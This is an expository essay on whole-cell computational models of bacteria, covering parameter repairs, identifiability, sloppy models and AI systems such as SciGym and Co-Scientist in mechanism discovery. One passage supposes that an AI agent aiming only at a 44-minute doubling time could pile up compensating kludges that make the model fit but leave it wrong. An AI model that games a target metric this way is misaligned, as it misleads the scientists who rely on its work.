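Other measurements could still test the model. The simulations agreed with measured values for the mass of RNA per cell, the speed of ribosomes and the number of places where DNA copying had begun. Some of these quantities are closely related to growth rate, so a model fitted to growth would probably get them partly right anyway. The simulations also reproduced a more surprising result from recent experiments. In fast-growing cells, the mass a cell added before dividing did not depend on its mass at birth, but in slow-growing cells it did.

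### Eight suspects and 256 combinations

The metabolic part of the model used a form of flux balance analysis, to which Macklin and colleagues had added 639 measured parameters for the speeds of 404 reactions. It had a separate problem: with all of these parameters included, the simulated cell used its food too inefficiently to grow at the known rate. The researchers first removed the limits on two enzymes, succinate dehydrogenase and fumarate reductase, and compared the resulting fluxes with a dataset they had withheld. Most of the fluxes agreed well, but those through succinate dehydrogenase and isocitrate dehydrogenase did not.

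They then switched off each speed limit in turn to see which ones affected these two fluxes. This added six suspects, for a total of nine. They set aside one, isocitrate dehydrogenase, because it belongs to a control circuit that biologists have not fully worked out. That left eight.

Testing eight limits one at a time can miss a problem that disappears only when two of them are off together, so the researchers ran a set of simulations for each of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of limits on and off. The combinations that best matched the measured fluxes and the growth per unit of glucose all lacked at least the limits on succinate dehydrogenase, NADH dehydrogenase, inorganic pyrophosphatase and glutathione reductase, so the researchers removed these four.

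Outside evidence indicated that the old value for NADH dehydrogenase was wrong. A measurement that the researchers had not used in the model, made with a more sensitive method, was about 23 times higher than earlier ones and closer to the speed that the repaired model implied. Membrane enzymes like this one are notoriously hard to measure in a test tube.

Trying every combination is practical only for a short list, because twenty suspected limits would need more than a million sets of simulations. The researchers had to shorten the list by testing limits one at a time, which could have dropped a limit that matters only in combination with another.

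### Predicting protein half-lives

Macklin and colleagues had also withheld measured counts of more than 2,000 proteins. The model's counts correlated strongly with the measured counts for proteins with at least 30 copies per cell, but showed no correlation for rarer proteins, where the measurements are unreliable.

To investigate the disagreements, the researchers compared how fast the cell makes each protein with how fast it loses it. In steady growth the two must be equal:

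copies made per minute = P × (ln 2 / half-life + ln 2 / doubling time)

where P is the number of copies and ln 2 is about 0.69. The half-life covers breakdown of the protein, and the doubling time covers dilution as the cell grows. Consider an invented protein with 1,000 copies in a cell that doubles every 44 minutes. If its half-life is two minutes, the cell must make about 362 copies a minute to keep up. If the half-life is ten hours, it needs only 17. If other data indicate that the cell makes about 20 a minute, a half-life of two minutes is probably wrong, though the error could also be in the count or the production rate.

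The two sides agreed to within a factor of ten for 85% of the proteins. For the rest, Macklin and colleagues suspected that the half-lives were wrong. These came from the N-end rule, which uses the amino acid at one end of a protein to predict how long the protein lasts. The researchers picked six proteins with large disagreements. The rule gave three of them a half-life of two minutes, but the model's data implied that they last much longer. It gave the other three a half-life of ten hours, but the data implied a much shorter one. The researchers then measured the half-lives and confirmed what the data had implied for all six.

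This is some of the best evidence for the model, because the predictions contradicted an established rule and the measurements were new. But these six proteins are a small share of the outliers, which probably number in the hundreds. The predictions also depended on the protein counts that the researchers had previously withheld, so they came from the combined data, not the original model alone.

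### A membrane problem caused by a half-life

The same analysis solved the puzzle of the enzyme CdsA. In many simulations, the cell ran out of CdsA and could not make enough lipids for its membrane. Artificially raising the expression of the *cdsA* gene let the simulated cell grow, but new measurements confirmed that expression is low, even though *E. coli* cannot live without the gene.

The half-life that the N-end rule gave CdsA seems to have been too short, so the simulated cell destroyed the enzyme almost as soon as it was made. In the laboratory, the protein was still abundant after 24 hours. With a half-life of about ten hours, the simulated cells grew normally, and the researchers no longer had to raise the gene's expression. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other six proteins, because the laboratory cells had been overproducing CdsA and the ten-hour half-life is an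 estimate.

The wrong number behind the lipid shortage was in the part of the model that breaks down proteins, though a biologist who saw the shortage would probably look for a mistake in lipid metabolism. Choi (2022), in *A computational whole-cell model of Escherichia coli*, found an even less obvious case after adding a module for the enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNA, a step in making proteins. The enzyme speeds measured in test tubes were too low to sustain growth, and on average the model needed speeds 14.5 times as high as the highest measurements. When Choi used the measured speed of the enzyme for arginine, the simulated cell had severe trouble copying its DNA, even though nothing was wrong with the DNA replication module. One protein in the DNA-copying machinery depends heavily on arginine, so the cell could not make enough of it.

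What looks like an error in one module is sometimes harmless in the assembled cell. Macklin and colleagues found that *E. coli* transcribes 72 essential genes less than once per cell cycle, on average. As a result, 23 essential proteins were at times absent from the simulated cells. A modeller who tested gene expression alone might well conclude that such a cell would die. In the full simulation, it lived off its stock of the substances these proteins help make. For example, an enzyme for making folate disappeared when one of its two parts ran out. The stock of a folate compound then fell, but recovered quickly once the cell made the missing part again.

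### How repairs use up the test data

Macklin and colleagues used most of their data twice, first to test the model and then to improve it:

| Measurement | What it tested | What the researchers then used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | The assembled model, which gave 125 minutes instead of 44 | Setting the transcription of RNA polymerase and ribosome genes |
| Numbers of RNA polymerases and ribosomes | The new transcription rates | Choosing which parameters to change |
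| Metabolic fluxes | The metabolic submodel | Choosing which speed limits to remove |
| Protein counts | The predicted counts | Finding half-lives that might be wrong |
| Half-lives of six proteins | The predictions that the N-end rule was wrong | Replacing the rule's values |
| Newer speed of NADH dehydrogenase | The speed implied by the repaired model | Nothing |

For example, the researchers chose among 256 combinations partly by how well they matched the metabolic fluxes, so good agreement with those fluxes is weaker evidence for the model.

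They were more careful with the protein counts. They entered the half-lives they had measured in the laboratory. Calculating new half-lives from the counts would have made the model match the counts automatically. The counts therefore remain a fair test for nearly all of the proteins.

### JCVI-syn3A and its 105-minute cycle

Thornburg and colleagues' simulation of JCVI-syn3A shows how hard it can be to separate fitting from prediction. Its cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* reports that an earlier model, which treated the cell as a well-mixed liquid, gave a cycle of 97 minutes. The newer model averaged about 105 minutes over 50 simulated cells.

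The match with experiments is not a fully independent test of the model. Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows. They used laboratory data on how far cells had copied their DNA, and on whether cells divide into equal halves, both to guide the simulations and to validate them. They also refined the model by repeatedly comparing it with experiments.

The cell's doubling time had shaped earlier work on its membrane. *A Dynamic Model for Cell Membrane Growth in a Genetically Minimal Cell* began by calculating how much of each membrane component the cell must make to double. Its simulated cells then doubled in 90 to 110 minutes. Given that calculation, an average close to the real doubling time is unsurprising, but the spread between cells is more informative. The 2026 model also grows its membrane by inserting lipids and proteins, so some of its accuracy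 may come from similar production targets.

Thornburg and colleagues report that the model also reproduces messenger RNA half-lives, the distribution of proteins and the number of ribosomes. Its clearest predictions are about how a dividing cell shares its molecules between its two daughters, and how much this varies between divisions. Measuring this in real cells would test the model more strongly than measuring the length of the cell cycle.

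The model also has known faults that don't show up in its timing. In living bacteria, several ribosomes often work on one messenger RNA at once. The model leaves this out, and its cells make less protein than they should. They still divide on schedule, so either protein production has little effect on division timing in the model or something else compensates.

Joining the modules was difficult here too, and one of the last problems the team solved was how the membrane and the DNA affect each other when both are moving. Plenty of Room adds that the builders had to apply a small extra force to separate the two chromosomes, because otherwise the cells would not divide. Biologists are still working out what separates them in real bacteria. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* lists several candidates, including proteins that pull DNA into loops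 and the arrangement of ribosomes. The extra force separates the chromosomes in the model, but it doesn't show which of these is responsible in real cells.

### The argument that errors cannot be traced

Philosophers have debated fixes of this sort in climate science, where models can exceed a million lines of code. *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (Yale Climate Connections, 2025) notes that no individual scientist fully understands such a model. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to trace the successes and failures of models this complex to particular modules.

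Lenhard and Winsberg's argument starts from what they call "fuzzy modularity". The modules of a climate model exchange results throughout a simulation, so the outcome depends on all of them together, much as the speed of DNA replication in *M. genitalium* depends on metabolism. Modellers also develop each new module inside the existing model and judge it by how well the whole model then performs.

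Modellers also use kludges, improvised fixes that make the current version work better but may not be right in general. The extra force on the chromosomes looks like one. Other parts of the model may come to depend on a kludge, which makes it hard to remove. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) makes a similar case about tuning, the adjustment of parameters to improve the whole model's results. Some tuning is unavoidable, but it gradually makes the modules less separate.

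Two errors in a model can cancel out. Suppose a real cell has 20,000 ribosomes that each add 15 amino acids a second, for a total of 300,000. A model with 10,000 ribosomes that each add 30 has the same total and grows at the right speed. If a modeller corrects only the number of ribosomes, the total doubles and the growth prediction gets worse, so the correction looks like a mistake when growth is the only test.

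According to Lenhard and Winsberg, a test of the whole model cannot show how much each module contributed to the result. They call this a form of confirmation holism, meaning that evidence supports or undermines the model only as a whole. In support, they cite projects that compared many climate models. The organisers had hoped to trace differences in results to particular modules but largely postponed or dropped that goal.

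O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists do trace errors. When one model gave surface temperatures that were too high after receiving new emissions data, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations. They concluded that the module simulating cloud formation was the main cause. Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that this module failed only in combination with the others. O'Loughlin points out that this answer could be used to dismiss any example, so no evidence from climate science could count against their claim. He also notes that Lenhard and Winsberg accept that scientists have traced some errors.

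*Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) describes a case that partly supports each side. Several recent climate models predicted implausibly large warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists replaced components one at a time and traced the high predictions to the treatment of clouds, which was more realistic than before. The new treatment may have made the predictions worse because the old one had been cancelling an error elsewhere in the model. If so, changing the treatment of clouds again could make the predictions plausible but leave the original error in place.

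### What the *E. coli* search shows about tracing errors

The work on *E. coli* is good evidence that tracing errors is possible. Macklin and colleagues found wrong half-lives in a model with more than 10,000 equations and confirmed the errors by experiment. They could do this because a laboratory can measure a real protein's half-life without the model, which separates an error in that value from any others in the model. In the ribosome example, counting the ribosomes in real cells would likewise show that 10,000 is wrong, even though correcting it makes the growth rate worse.

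The search also supports Lenhard and Winsberg's weaker claim that tracing errors is extremely difficult. CdsA first looked like a problem of gene expression. The slow doubling time disappeared only when the researchers increased both RNA polymerases and ribosomes, so the extra 81 minutes can't be divided between the two in a single way. The repair to the transcription rates for RNA polymerases and ribosomes is also less secure than the half-lives. It brought the numbers of both close to measured values, but the researchers had considered those values when choosing the repair. Other changes might have worked as well, a problem known as poor identifiability.

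The search didn't require anyone to follow all 10,000 equations. A program can vary the parameters, rank their effects and run the 256 combinations for any model with labelled parameters, whoever wrote it. But to interpret the results, the researchers had to know that isocitrate dehydrogenase belongs to a poorly understood circuit and that the N-end rule has exceptions. An AI agent that reads the literature might supply much of this biological knowledge, but someone would still have to measure the half-lives. For a species with few published measurements, the search might produce only a list of suspect parameters.

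An AI agent that repairs a whole-cell model could also produce kludges much faster than people do. If its only goal is a doubling time of 44 minutes, raising the expression of *cdsA* works as well as correcting the half-life. It may even be easier to find, because the lipid shortage suggests a lack of the enzyme. After a few hundred such repairs, a biologist could still measure any single half-life or enzyme speed, but correcting that value in the model might make the whole model worse, because the agent had adjusted other values to compensate for the error.

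## Why a model can fit the data and have the wrong mechanism

Either raising the expression of *cdsA* or lengthening its protein's half-life gives the simulated *E. coli* cell enough of the enzyme, because the amount of a protein depends on how fast the cell makes and loses it. Someone who measures only the amount can't tell which rate needs correcting. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the available data can't determine a parameter or mechanism uniquely.

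### One measurement and two unknown rates

If the cell in the protein example from the first section makes k copies a minute and loses a fraction d of its copies each minute, then

dP/dt = k − dP,

and P settles at k/d. With the original values, k = 10 and d = 0.1, that is 100 copies. With k = 100 and d = 1, it is also 100. Counting the copies more accurately, or in a thousand more cells, would not help, because both versions of the model predict exactly the same number.

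The versions differ in how fast the cell recovers from a disturbance. If something removes half the copies, the shortfall halves every ln 2/d minutes, which is 6.9 minutes when d = 0.1 and 0.69 minutes when d = 1. After two minutes, the slow cell has 59 copies and the fast one has 93, so a single count distinguishes them. After an hour, both cells are back to 100 and a count no longer distinguishes them.

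Even a complete record of the recovery may not be enough to determine k. Laboratories often attach a glowing label to a protein and measure the brightness, without knowing how much light each copy gives off. The speed of recovery still reveals d, but a k of 20 with a label half as bright would fit the data as well as a k of 10.

### When no experiment of the same kind can help

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that detects such problems for an AI agent. It builds a sensitivity matrix with a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the change in the predicted measurement when the parameter changes slightly. With changes expressed as percentages, the settled protein count gives the row (1, −1), because raising k by 1% raises the count by 1% and raising d by 1% lowers it by 1%. Raising both by 1% leaves the count unchanged. A second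 experiment, with a drug that halves production, gives the same row. Measuring the count two minutes after a disturbance adds a different row, so any change to k, d or both now alters at least one prediction.

When an agent stops improving, the program returns one of three verdicts: the data are sufficient and the agent should keep searching, a better experiment of the same kind would help, or no experiment of that kind can help. One test case was a drug taken by mouth. Its concentration in the blood depends on the fraction absorbed divided by the volume the drug spreads through, so absorbing half the dose into 20 litres looks the same as absorbing all of it into 40. No number of oral doses can distinguish the two. The program recommended injecting the drug into a vein, so that the whole dose enters the blood, as pharmacologists already do.

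Withheld data do not solve the problem if they come from the same kind of experiment. Shetty and Braga-Neto show that if a kind of experiment cannot detect a change in the parameters, neither can any score calculated from predictions of those experiments. A modeller could fit k and d to settled protein counts under 50 conditions, test the model on 50 withheld counts and get an excellent score even if d were wrong by a factor of ten.

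The program's result applies only to the given model near the given parameter values, so it could be misleading if the equations are wrong. If the program cannot work with the equations directly, it has to sample possible experiments. Finding none that help is then strong evidence, but not proof, that none can.

### Sloppy models

In large models, the data often constrain some combinations of parameters too weakly to be useful. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms, with from about ten to more than 200 parameters each. They calculated how far each model's simulated time courses moved from the originals when the parameters changed. This misfit is zero at the published parameter values and curves upwards around them, steeply in some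 directions and gently in others.

For the settled protein count, let x and y be small proportional changes in k and d. The misfit is then ½(x − y)², up to a constant factor, and its curvature matrix is

| | k | d |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | −1 |
| d | −1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix give the curvature along its main directions. The eigenvalue is 2 for changing k and d in opposite directions, which quickly worsens the fit, and 0 for changing them together, which leaves the fit unchanged.

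In 16 of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The distance that parameters can move without spoiling the fit is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so they could move over a thousand times as far in the loosest direction as in the tightest. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models "sloppy". The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between the parameter combinations that matter and those a modeller could ignore.

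Much more data of the same kind may not be enough to determine the parameters. The researchers calculated how precisely a modeller could estimate them with exactly the right equations and 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

A model can predict well even when the data barely constrain its individual parameters. Brown and colleagues fitted a model of growth-factor signalling in rat cells, with 48 parameters, to 68 data points. Every parameter's plausible range spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made precise predictions about how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions were precise because the fit had constrained the combinations of parameters that the cells' behaviour depends on.

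Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore advise modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameters. Measuring each parameter separately can give worse predictions than fitting the model to data. If a modeller measures k and d separately, each to within 20%, the error in k/d is about 28%. Fitting the model to a settled count that is accurate to 1% gives k/d to within 1%, even though k and d remain unknown.

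This argument works only for predictions that depend on the combinations the data have fixed. If we know only that k/d is 100, we can predict that halving production will leave 50 copies, but not how long the change will take. A program can check whether the data determine a prediction by collecting many parameter sets that fit the data, making the prediction with each set and comparing the results, without anyone having to understand the model. But every set uses the same equations, so if those equations are wrong, the predictions can all agree and still be wrong.

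### Profile likelihood

The curvature matrix describes the fit only near the best parameter values. To test a wider range, modellers use profile likelihood. They fix one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time and record the misfit. They usually measure misfit by dividing each error by the measurement's standard error and summing the squares. Values of the fixed parameter that raise the misfit by less than 3.84 above its minimum form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

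Suppose a modeller knows that the protein count settles at exactly 100. Any value of d fits perfectly if k = 100d, so the profile is flat and d is not identifiable. The modeller then removes half the copies and counts 59 two minutes later, with a standard error of 5. Values of d above about 0.24 no longer fit, because the count would have recovered too far. But values close to zero still fit, because they would leave the count near 50, which is less than two standard errors from 59. With a standard error of 2, the interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.15, which would determine d to within roughly 50%.

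A profile that is flat in both directions usually means the modeller needs a different kind of measurement, while for one that rises on only one side, a more accurate measurement may be enough. The method takes a lot of computation for large models. Testing 20 values for each of the 19,119 parameters in the *E. coli* whole-cell model would take about 380,000 refits, and each refit would need many simulations.

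### Different mechanisms with the same fit

In the examples so far, the equations were right and only the numbers were uncertain. Two models can also contain different reactions and fit equally well. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug might compete with the enzyme's substrate, the molecule it acts on, or it might attach elsewhere on the enzyme. With substrate concentration S and drug concentration I, the usual equations for the reaction rate are

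competing: v = V S / (K(1 + I/Kᵢ) + S)

attaching elsewhere: v = V S / ((K + S)(1 + I/Kᵢ))

Here V is the highest possible rate, K is the substrate concentration that gives half that rate without the drug, and Kᵢ describes how tightly the drug binds. If V = 100, K = 1 and I = Kᵢ, the rates are:

| Substrate | No drug | Drug competes | Drug attaches elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
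| 100 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 49.5 |

With little substrate, the drug roughly halves the rate under either mechanism, and a small change to Kᵢ would remove the remaining difference. With plenty of substrate, a competing drug has almost no effect because the substrate outcompetes it for the enzyme. The difference could matter in a living cell, where blocking an enzyme tends to make its substrate pile up.

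McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is normal when scientists infer mechanisms from observations alone. The nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease fitted the evidence well, since foul-smelling places did have more disease and cleaning them up often improved health. More records of smells and deaths would not have shown whether bad air was the cause. The evidence for germs became convincing when new observations distinguished exposure to particular microbes from exposure to the smell.

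McCormick worries that language models turn a set of incompatible explanations into one fluent story. Scientists do this too, but a language model can do it quickly and on a large scale. He concedes that nobody has established how often it happens. He wants anyone who proposes a mechanism to state the assumptions that single it out, run a test that could distinguish it from rival mechanisms, or report the rivals that remain.

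Reporting rival models is more practical when AI can write them with little effort. A laboratory studying human embryo implantation, for example, could ask an agent for 50 models that use different adhesion proteins or triggers. If 20 of them reproduce the reported timing, matching it is poor evidence for any one of them.

### Confirmed but not proved

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued more generally, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, that models of natural systems cannot be verified. They use "verify" to mean showing that a model is true, not just that it is built correctly. In their view, this is possible only for a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where people know all the components. Natural systems are open, so a modeller always has to make assumptions about inputs and conditions that nobody has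 fully measured.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model is true, because a different model, or two errors that cancel out, could have produced the same prediction. Correct predictions can only make a model more probable, and they do so more strongly when they are numerous and varied. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the model or in one of the assumptions added to make the prediction.

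Oreskes and colleagues were writing about models of groundwater and the Earth's crust, but a flask of bacteria is an open system too. The errors that Bernstein and colleagues attributed to their *E. coli* models came largely from vitamins that were in the flask although nobody had added them. Still, biologists have an advantage over geologists, because they can rule out many alternatives by growing hundreds of nearly identical cultures, choosing the food and disturbing one gene at a time.

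Any scientific theory could fit the data and have the wrong mechanism, including theories that engineers safely rely on. This is a good reason not to call a cell model proved, but it doesn't show how much to trust one. That depends on which rival models still fit the data, and whether they differ on anything the user cares about.

### Simulated organisms with a known mechanism

Nobody can look up the true mechanism of a real cell to check an AI system's answer, but researchers can test the system on a simulation whose mechanism is known. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents SciGym, a benchmark made of 350 models from the BioModels repository. An agent receives the list of substances in a model but not the reactions, and the names are scrambled so that it cannot recall the published version. It then has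 up to 20 rounds to choose starting amounts, see how every substance changes over time and analyse the results with its own code before it must submit a model.

The team tested six language models on the 137 smallest systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, but on average it recovered only 17% of the reactions, and 21% of the reactions it proposed were right. Ignoring modifiers, which are substances such as enzymes that change a reaction's speed without being used up, raised these figures to 32% and 38%. No model found more than 9% of the links between modifiers and other substances.

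Modifiers are hard to find because their effect is easy to miss when their amount stays constant. Suppose a reaction runs at a rate of 5 × E × S, where E is the amount of enzyme and S is the amount of substrate. If E is 2 in every experiment, the simpler rule 10 × S fits perfectly. The agent has to change E to discover that it matters. SciGym allowed agents to make such changes, so many of these failures probably came from a poor choice of experiments.

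The prediction error also rose with the size of the system. For two of the language models, it went from about 0.1 with two reactions to about 0.55 with ten, where 0 is a perfect match. When the researchers slightly changed the starting amounts, the submitted models became less accurate, which suggests that the agents had partly fitted their models to the particular experiments they ran.

SciGym's measurements have no noise and every substance is visible, which makes it easier than a laboratory in some ways. But Duan and colleagues acknowledge that changing the starting amounts doesn't guarantee that an agent can recover every system. A low score might therefore partly reflect questions that the permitted experiments can't answer. Shetty and Braga-Neto found this problem in two of the simulated physical worlds in the DiscoverPhysics benchmark, where the grading rewarded a distinction that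 no permitted experiment could reveal. In those two worlds, all 15 attempts that predicted the motion accurately received a failing grade for their explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem.

SciGym's scores come from language models dating from October 2024 to April 2025 and are now badly out of date. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published scores for newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026), a set of simulated discovery tasks that includes circuits and chemical reactions but not cells. It excludes cases that the allowed experiments cannot settle. In a small pilot on its harder levels, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85% of the tasks, while a program that reasons ideally from the evidence solved about 94%. The gap was wider on the longest tasks, which required eight or more successive conclusions about the same hidden system.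 Sol solved 8 of these 14 tasks, and the ideal program solved 13. Current agents would therefore probably do far better on SciGym than the six models originally tested, although a cell model with hundreds of reactions also requires a long series of conclusions that depend on one another.

### Choosing the experiment on which models disagree

An agent with several rival models can calculate which experiment would best distinguish between them. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that does this. A language model proposes candidate equations. Ordinary numerical software then fits their parameters and weights each candidate by how well it explains the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The program searches for the experiment on which the candidates' predictions differ most, runs it and updates the weights. If even the best candidate fits badly, the program prompts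 the language model for new ones.

The program measures disagreement at a possible experiment x as

V(x) = Σ w (μ(x) − μ̄(x))²,

where w is a candidate's weight, μ(x) is its prediction and μ̄(x) is the weighted average of all the predictions. Suppose the two explanations of the drug each have a weight of ½. At a substrate level of 0.1, V is about 0.01. At 100, the predictions are 98.0 and 49.5, each about 24.3 from the average, and V is about 589. The program would therefore choose the high level.

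This formula is a quick substitute for expected information gain, the average amount by which a result would reduce uncertainty about which candidate is right. Two equally likely candidates leave one bit of uncertainty. If measurements have a standard error of 5, an experiment at the high substrate level would remove almost all of that uncertainty, while one at the low level would remove almost none. Information gain can't exceed one bit here, but V keeps growing as the predictions move apart, so the two measures won't always favour the same experiment.

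Murphy tested the method on 57 simulated enzymes, where the agent could vary seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and the amount of inhibitor. After 25 measurements, its equations met the benchmark's standard of accuracy in 78% of runs. An earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab, met it in 16%, though it did not always submit a usable equation. In a comparison on 12 enzymes, choosing experiments by disagreement rather than at random cut the prediction error by 69% or 87%, depending on the fitting method.

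These scores measure prediction, so an equation can pass with the wrong mechanism. For one enzyme, the agent found the true equation but multiplied it by three extra factors, one each for a second substrate, the reaction's product and acidity. None of these affected the simulated enzyme, yet the equation was accurate enough to pass. Murphy scores prediction on the grounds that different mechanisms can give similar answers even about new interventions. That is reasonable for someone who only needs the reaction rate, but this equation would mislead a biologist who wanted to know whether acidity affects the enzyme.

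Yuh and colleagues also checked whether their system found the exact form of the equation. In one test, they put the true form on a list with 11 alternatives that Claude Opus 5.5 had proposed, and provided 20 measurements from randomly chosen experiments. Claude picked the true form 79% of the time, and numerical software that weighed the evidence picked it 85% of the time. On the enzyme tasks, both were right at least 96% of the time. For simple enzymes, then, proposing the right equation may be harder than recognising it.

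A search for experiments on which the candidate explanations disagree considers only the explanations on the list. Suppose the drug competes with the substrate for the transporter that carries the substrate into the cell, and has no effect on the enzyme. If uptake limits the reaction, adding plenty of substrate to the culture overcomes the drug, just as it would if the drug competed at the enzyme. The program would give nearly all the weight to competition at the enzyme, and because that equation fits well, nothing would trigger a request for new candidates. A test on the purified enzyme, outside the cell, would expose the mistake, but both explanations on the list have the drug acting on the enzyme, so nothing in the search would lead the program to choose that test.

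## Experiments designed to refute a proposed mechanism

A test on a purified enzyme can also check a number that a whole-cell model implies but nobody has measured. Karr and colleagues had suspected from the mutant without *thyA* that their *Mycoplasma genitalium* model had the wrong speed for the enzyme Tdk. In *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues (2013) looked for more such errors and then measured the enzymes' speeds.

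The researchers repeatedly used the model to predict the result of an experiment, had the laboratory do the experiment, and looked for mismatches. For each mismatch, they proposed a change to the model that would remove it. A change that removed the mismatch could still be another kludge, so they measured something else that the change implied and discarded the change if the measurement disagreed.

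### From slow mutants to enzyme speeds

The researchers compared simulated and measured growth for all 86 mutants that grew well enough to measure, each with one disrupted gene. The model's predictions were correct for 84% of them. Guessing that every mutant grows as fast as the normal cell would have been correct for 94%, so the growth rates are poor evidence for the model and were more useful for finding its errors.

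Eighteen mutants differed significantly from the simulation, four of them by less than 20%. For four of the remaining 14, biologists knew little or nothing about what the disrupted gene does. For each of the other ten, the researchers proposed a function that the model lacked or misrepresented. They could test only three of these proposals with established methods, and all three concerned metabolism.

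To find a suspect enzyme, they used the reduced cost, a by-product of flux balance analysis (FBA) that measures how much growth would change if the flux through a reaction changed by one unit. In the four-reaction cell from the first section, an extra unit of sugar uptake adds half a unit of growth when oxygen is plentiful, so uptake limits growth. Only two reactions limited growth in the mutant without *thyA* but not in the normal cell, and Tdk catalyzes both.

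The same method pointed to an enzyme called Pdp in a second mutant. It failed for the third, probably because the reactions around the missing gene form several interlocking cycles. For that mutant, the researchers instead limited reactions in the simulation and looked for one whose limit slowed the mutant much more than the normal cell. They found the reaction catalyzed by the enzyme GlpK. An ordinary FBA model, without the limits that the rest of the simulated cell imposes, showed no notable differences between the mutants and the normal cell.

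In all three cases, the model already contained a reaction that could compensate for the lost gene, but probably at the wrong speed. The builders had estimated these speeds from other organisms. Sanghvi and colleagues therefore varied each enzyme's speed (reactions per second per enzyme molecule) until the simulated mutant grew at about the measured rate. They then made the three *M. genitalium* enzymes in *E. coli*, purified them and measured their speeds.

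| Enzyme | Speed inferred from the mutants (per second) | Speed measured (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Tdk | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Pdp | 0.5, with no upper limit | 78.1 |
| GlpK | 0.46 | 0.80 |

The measured speeds differed from the builders' original estimates by factors of 10 to 10,000, so the model had helped find real errors. But the three tests varied in difficulty. The growth data allowed only a narrow range of speeds for Tdk, while almost any fast enzyme would have passed the test for Pdp.

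The result for GlpK is the most awkward, because the simulated mutant matched the real one better with the inferred speed than with the measured one. Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that the cell may be short of glycerol, which GlpK acts on. If so, the inferred speed partly compensated for a shortage that the model leaves out. Even so, entering the measured speeds improved the predictions for all three mutants without spoiling those for the others.

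A program could do most of this search, and a biochemist can measure Tdk without understanding the rest of the simulated cell. But the method requires the model's claim to be about something a laboratory can isolate, so it can't test a claim about a single number in a learned model's embedding.

By 2008, the laboratory robots Adam and Eve were testing substances in yeast cells, evaluating the results and choosing the next substance themselves, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Systems built on language models can propose mechanisms in far more areas of biology, but people usually still do the experiments.

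### Co-Scientist and the phage islands

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes several tests of it. In the best known test, researchers asked how certain pieces of DNA, here called phage islands, spread between species of bacteria. Phage islands can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

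A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a head, which holds its DNA, and often a tail, which attaches to a bacterium. Phage islands of this type can build heads but not tails. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that a laboratory there had found that these islands take tails from unrelated phages. Some can use tails from different phage species. Because the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, an island with a new tail can reach a new bacterial species.

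The laboratory had not yet published this result when it put the question to Co-Scientist. The system answered in two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands interact with the tails of diverse phages and so widen their range of hosts. This matched the laboratory's finding, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025).

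This was a fair test in one respect, because the experiments were finished and a wrong answer would have been obvious. The dispute is about how much of the answer had already been published. A comment on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quotes a New Scientist report that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by the team, which described how these islands take phage tails to spread. At the time, the team thought that an island could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. It later found that islands can also use tails floating outside cells. José Penadés, one of the laboratory's leaders, told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces.

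Because the islands were already known to take tails, Co-Scientist only had to infer that they take them from many kinds of phage and reach new species that way. This inference was useful, and the laboratory had not made it at first. But New Scientist suggested that the system might have succeeded by overlooking the supposed limit that had held the researchers back. A single correct answer can't show whether Co-Scientist had a good reason to reject the limit or simply missed it. Comparing its two days with the laboratory's years of research is also misleading, since the laboratory spent much of that time on experiments and Co-Scientist did none.

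The case fits a broader assessment in *AI for Biologists*, where Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) argue that agents draw on what people have already documented when they choose analyses and interpret the results. They also cite independent evaluations in which current agents were unreliable on realistic analysis tasks.

### Drugs that worked for uncertain reasons

Laboratories have also tested some of Co-Scientist's predictions. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, specialists chose five drugs from its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. In a harder test, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Specialists chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

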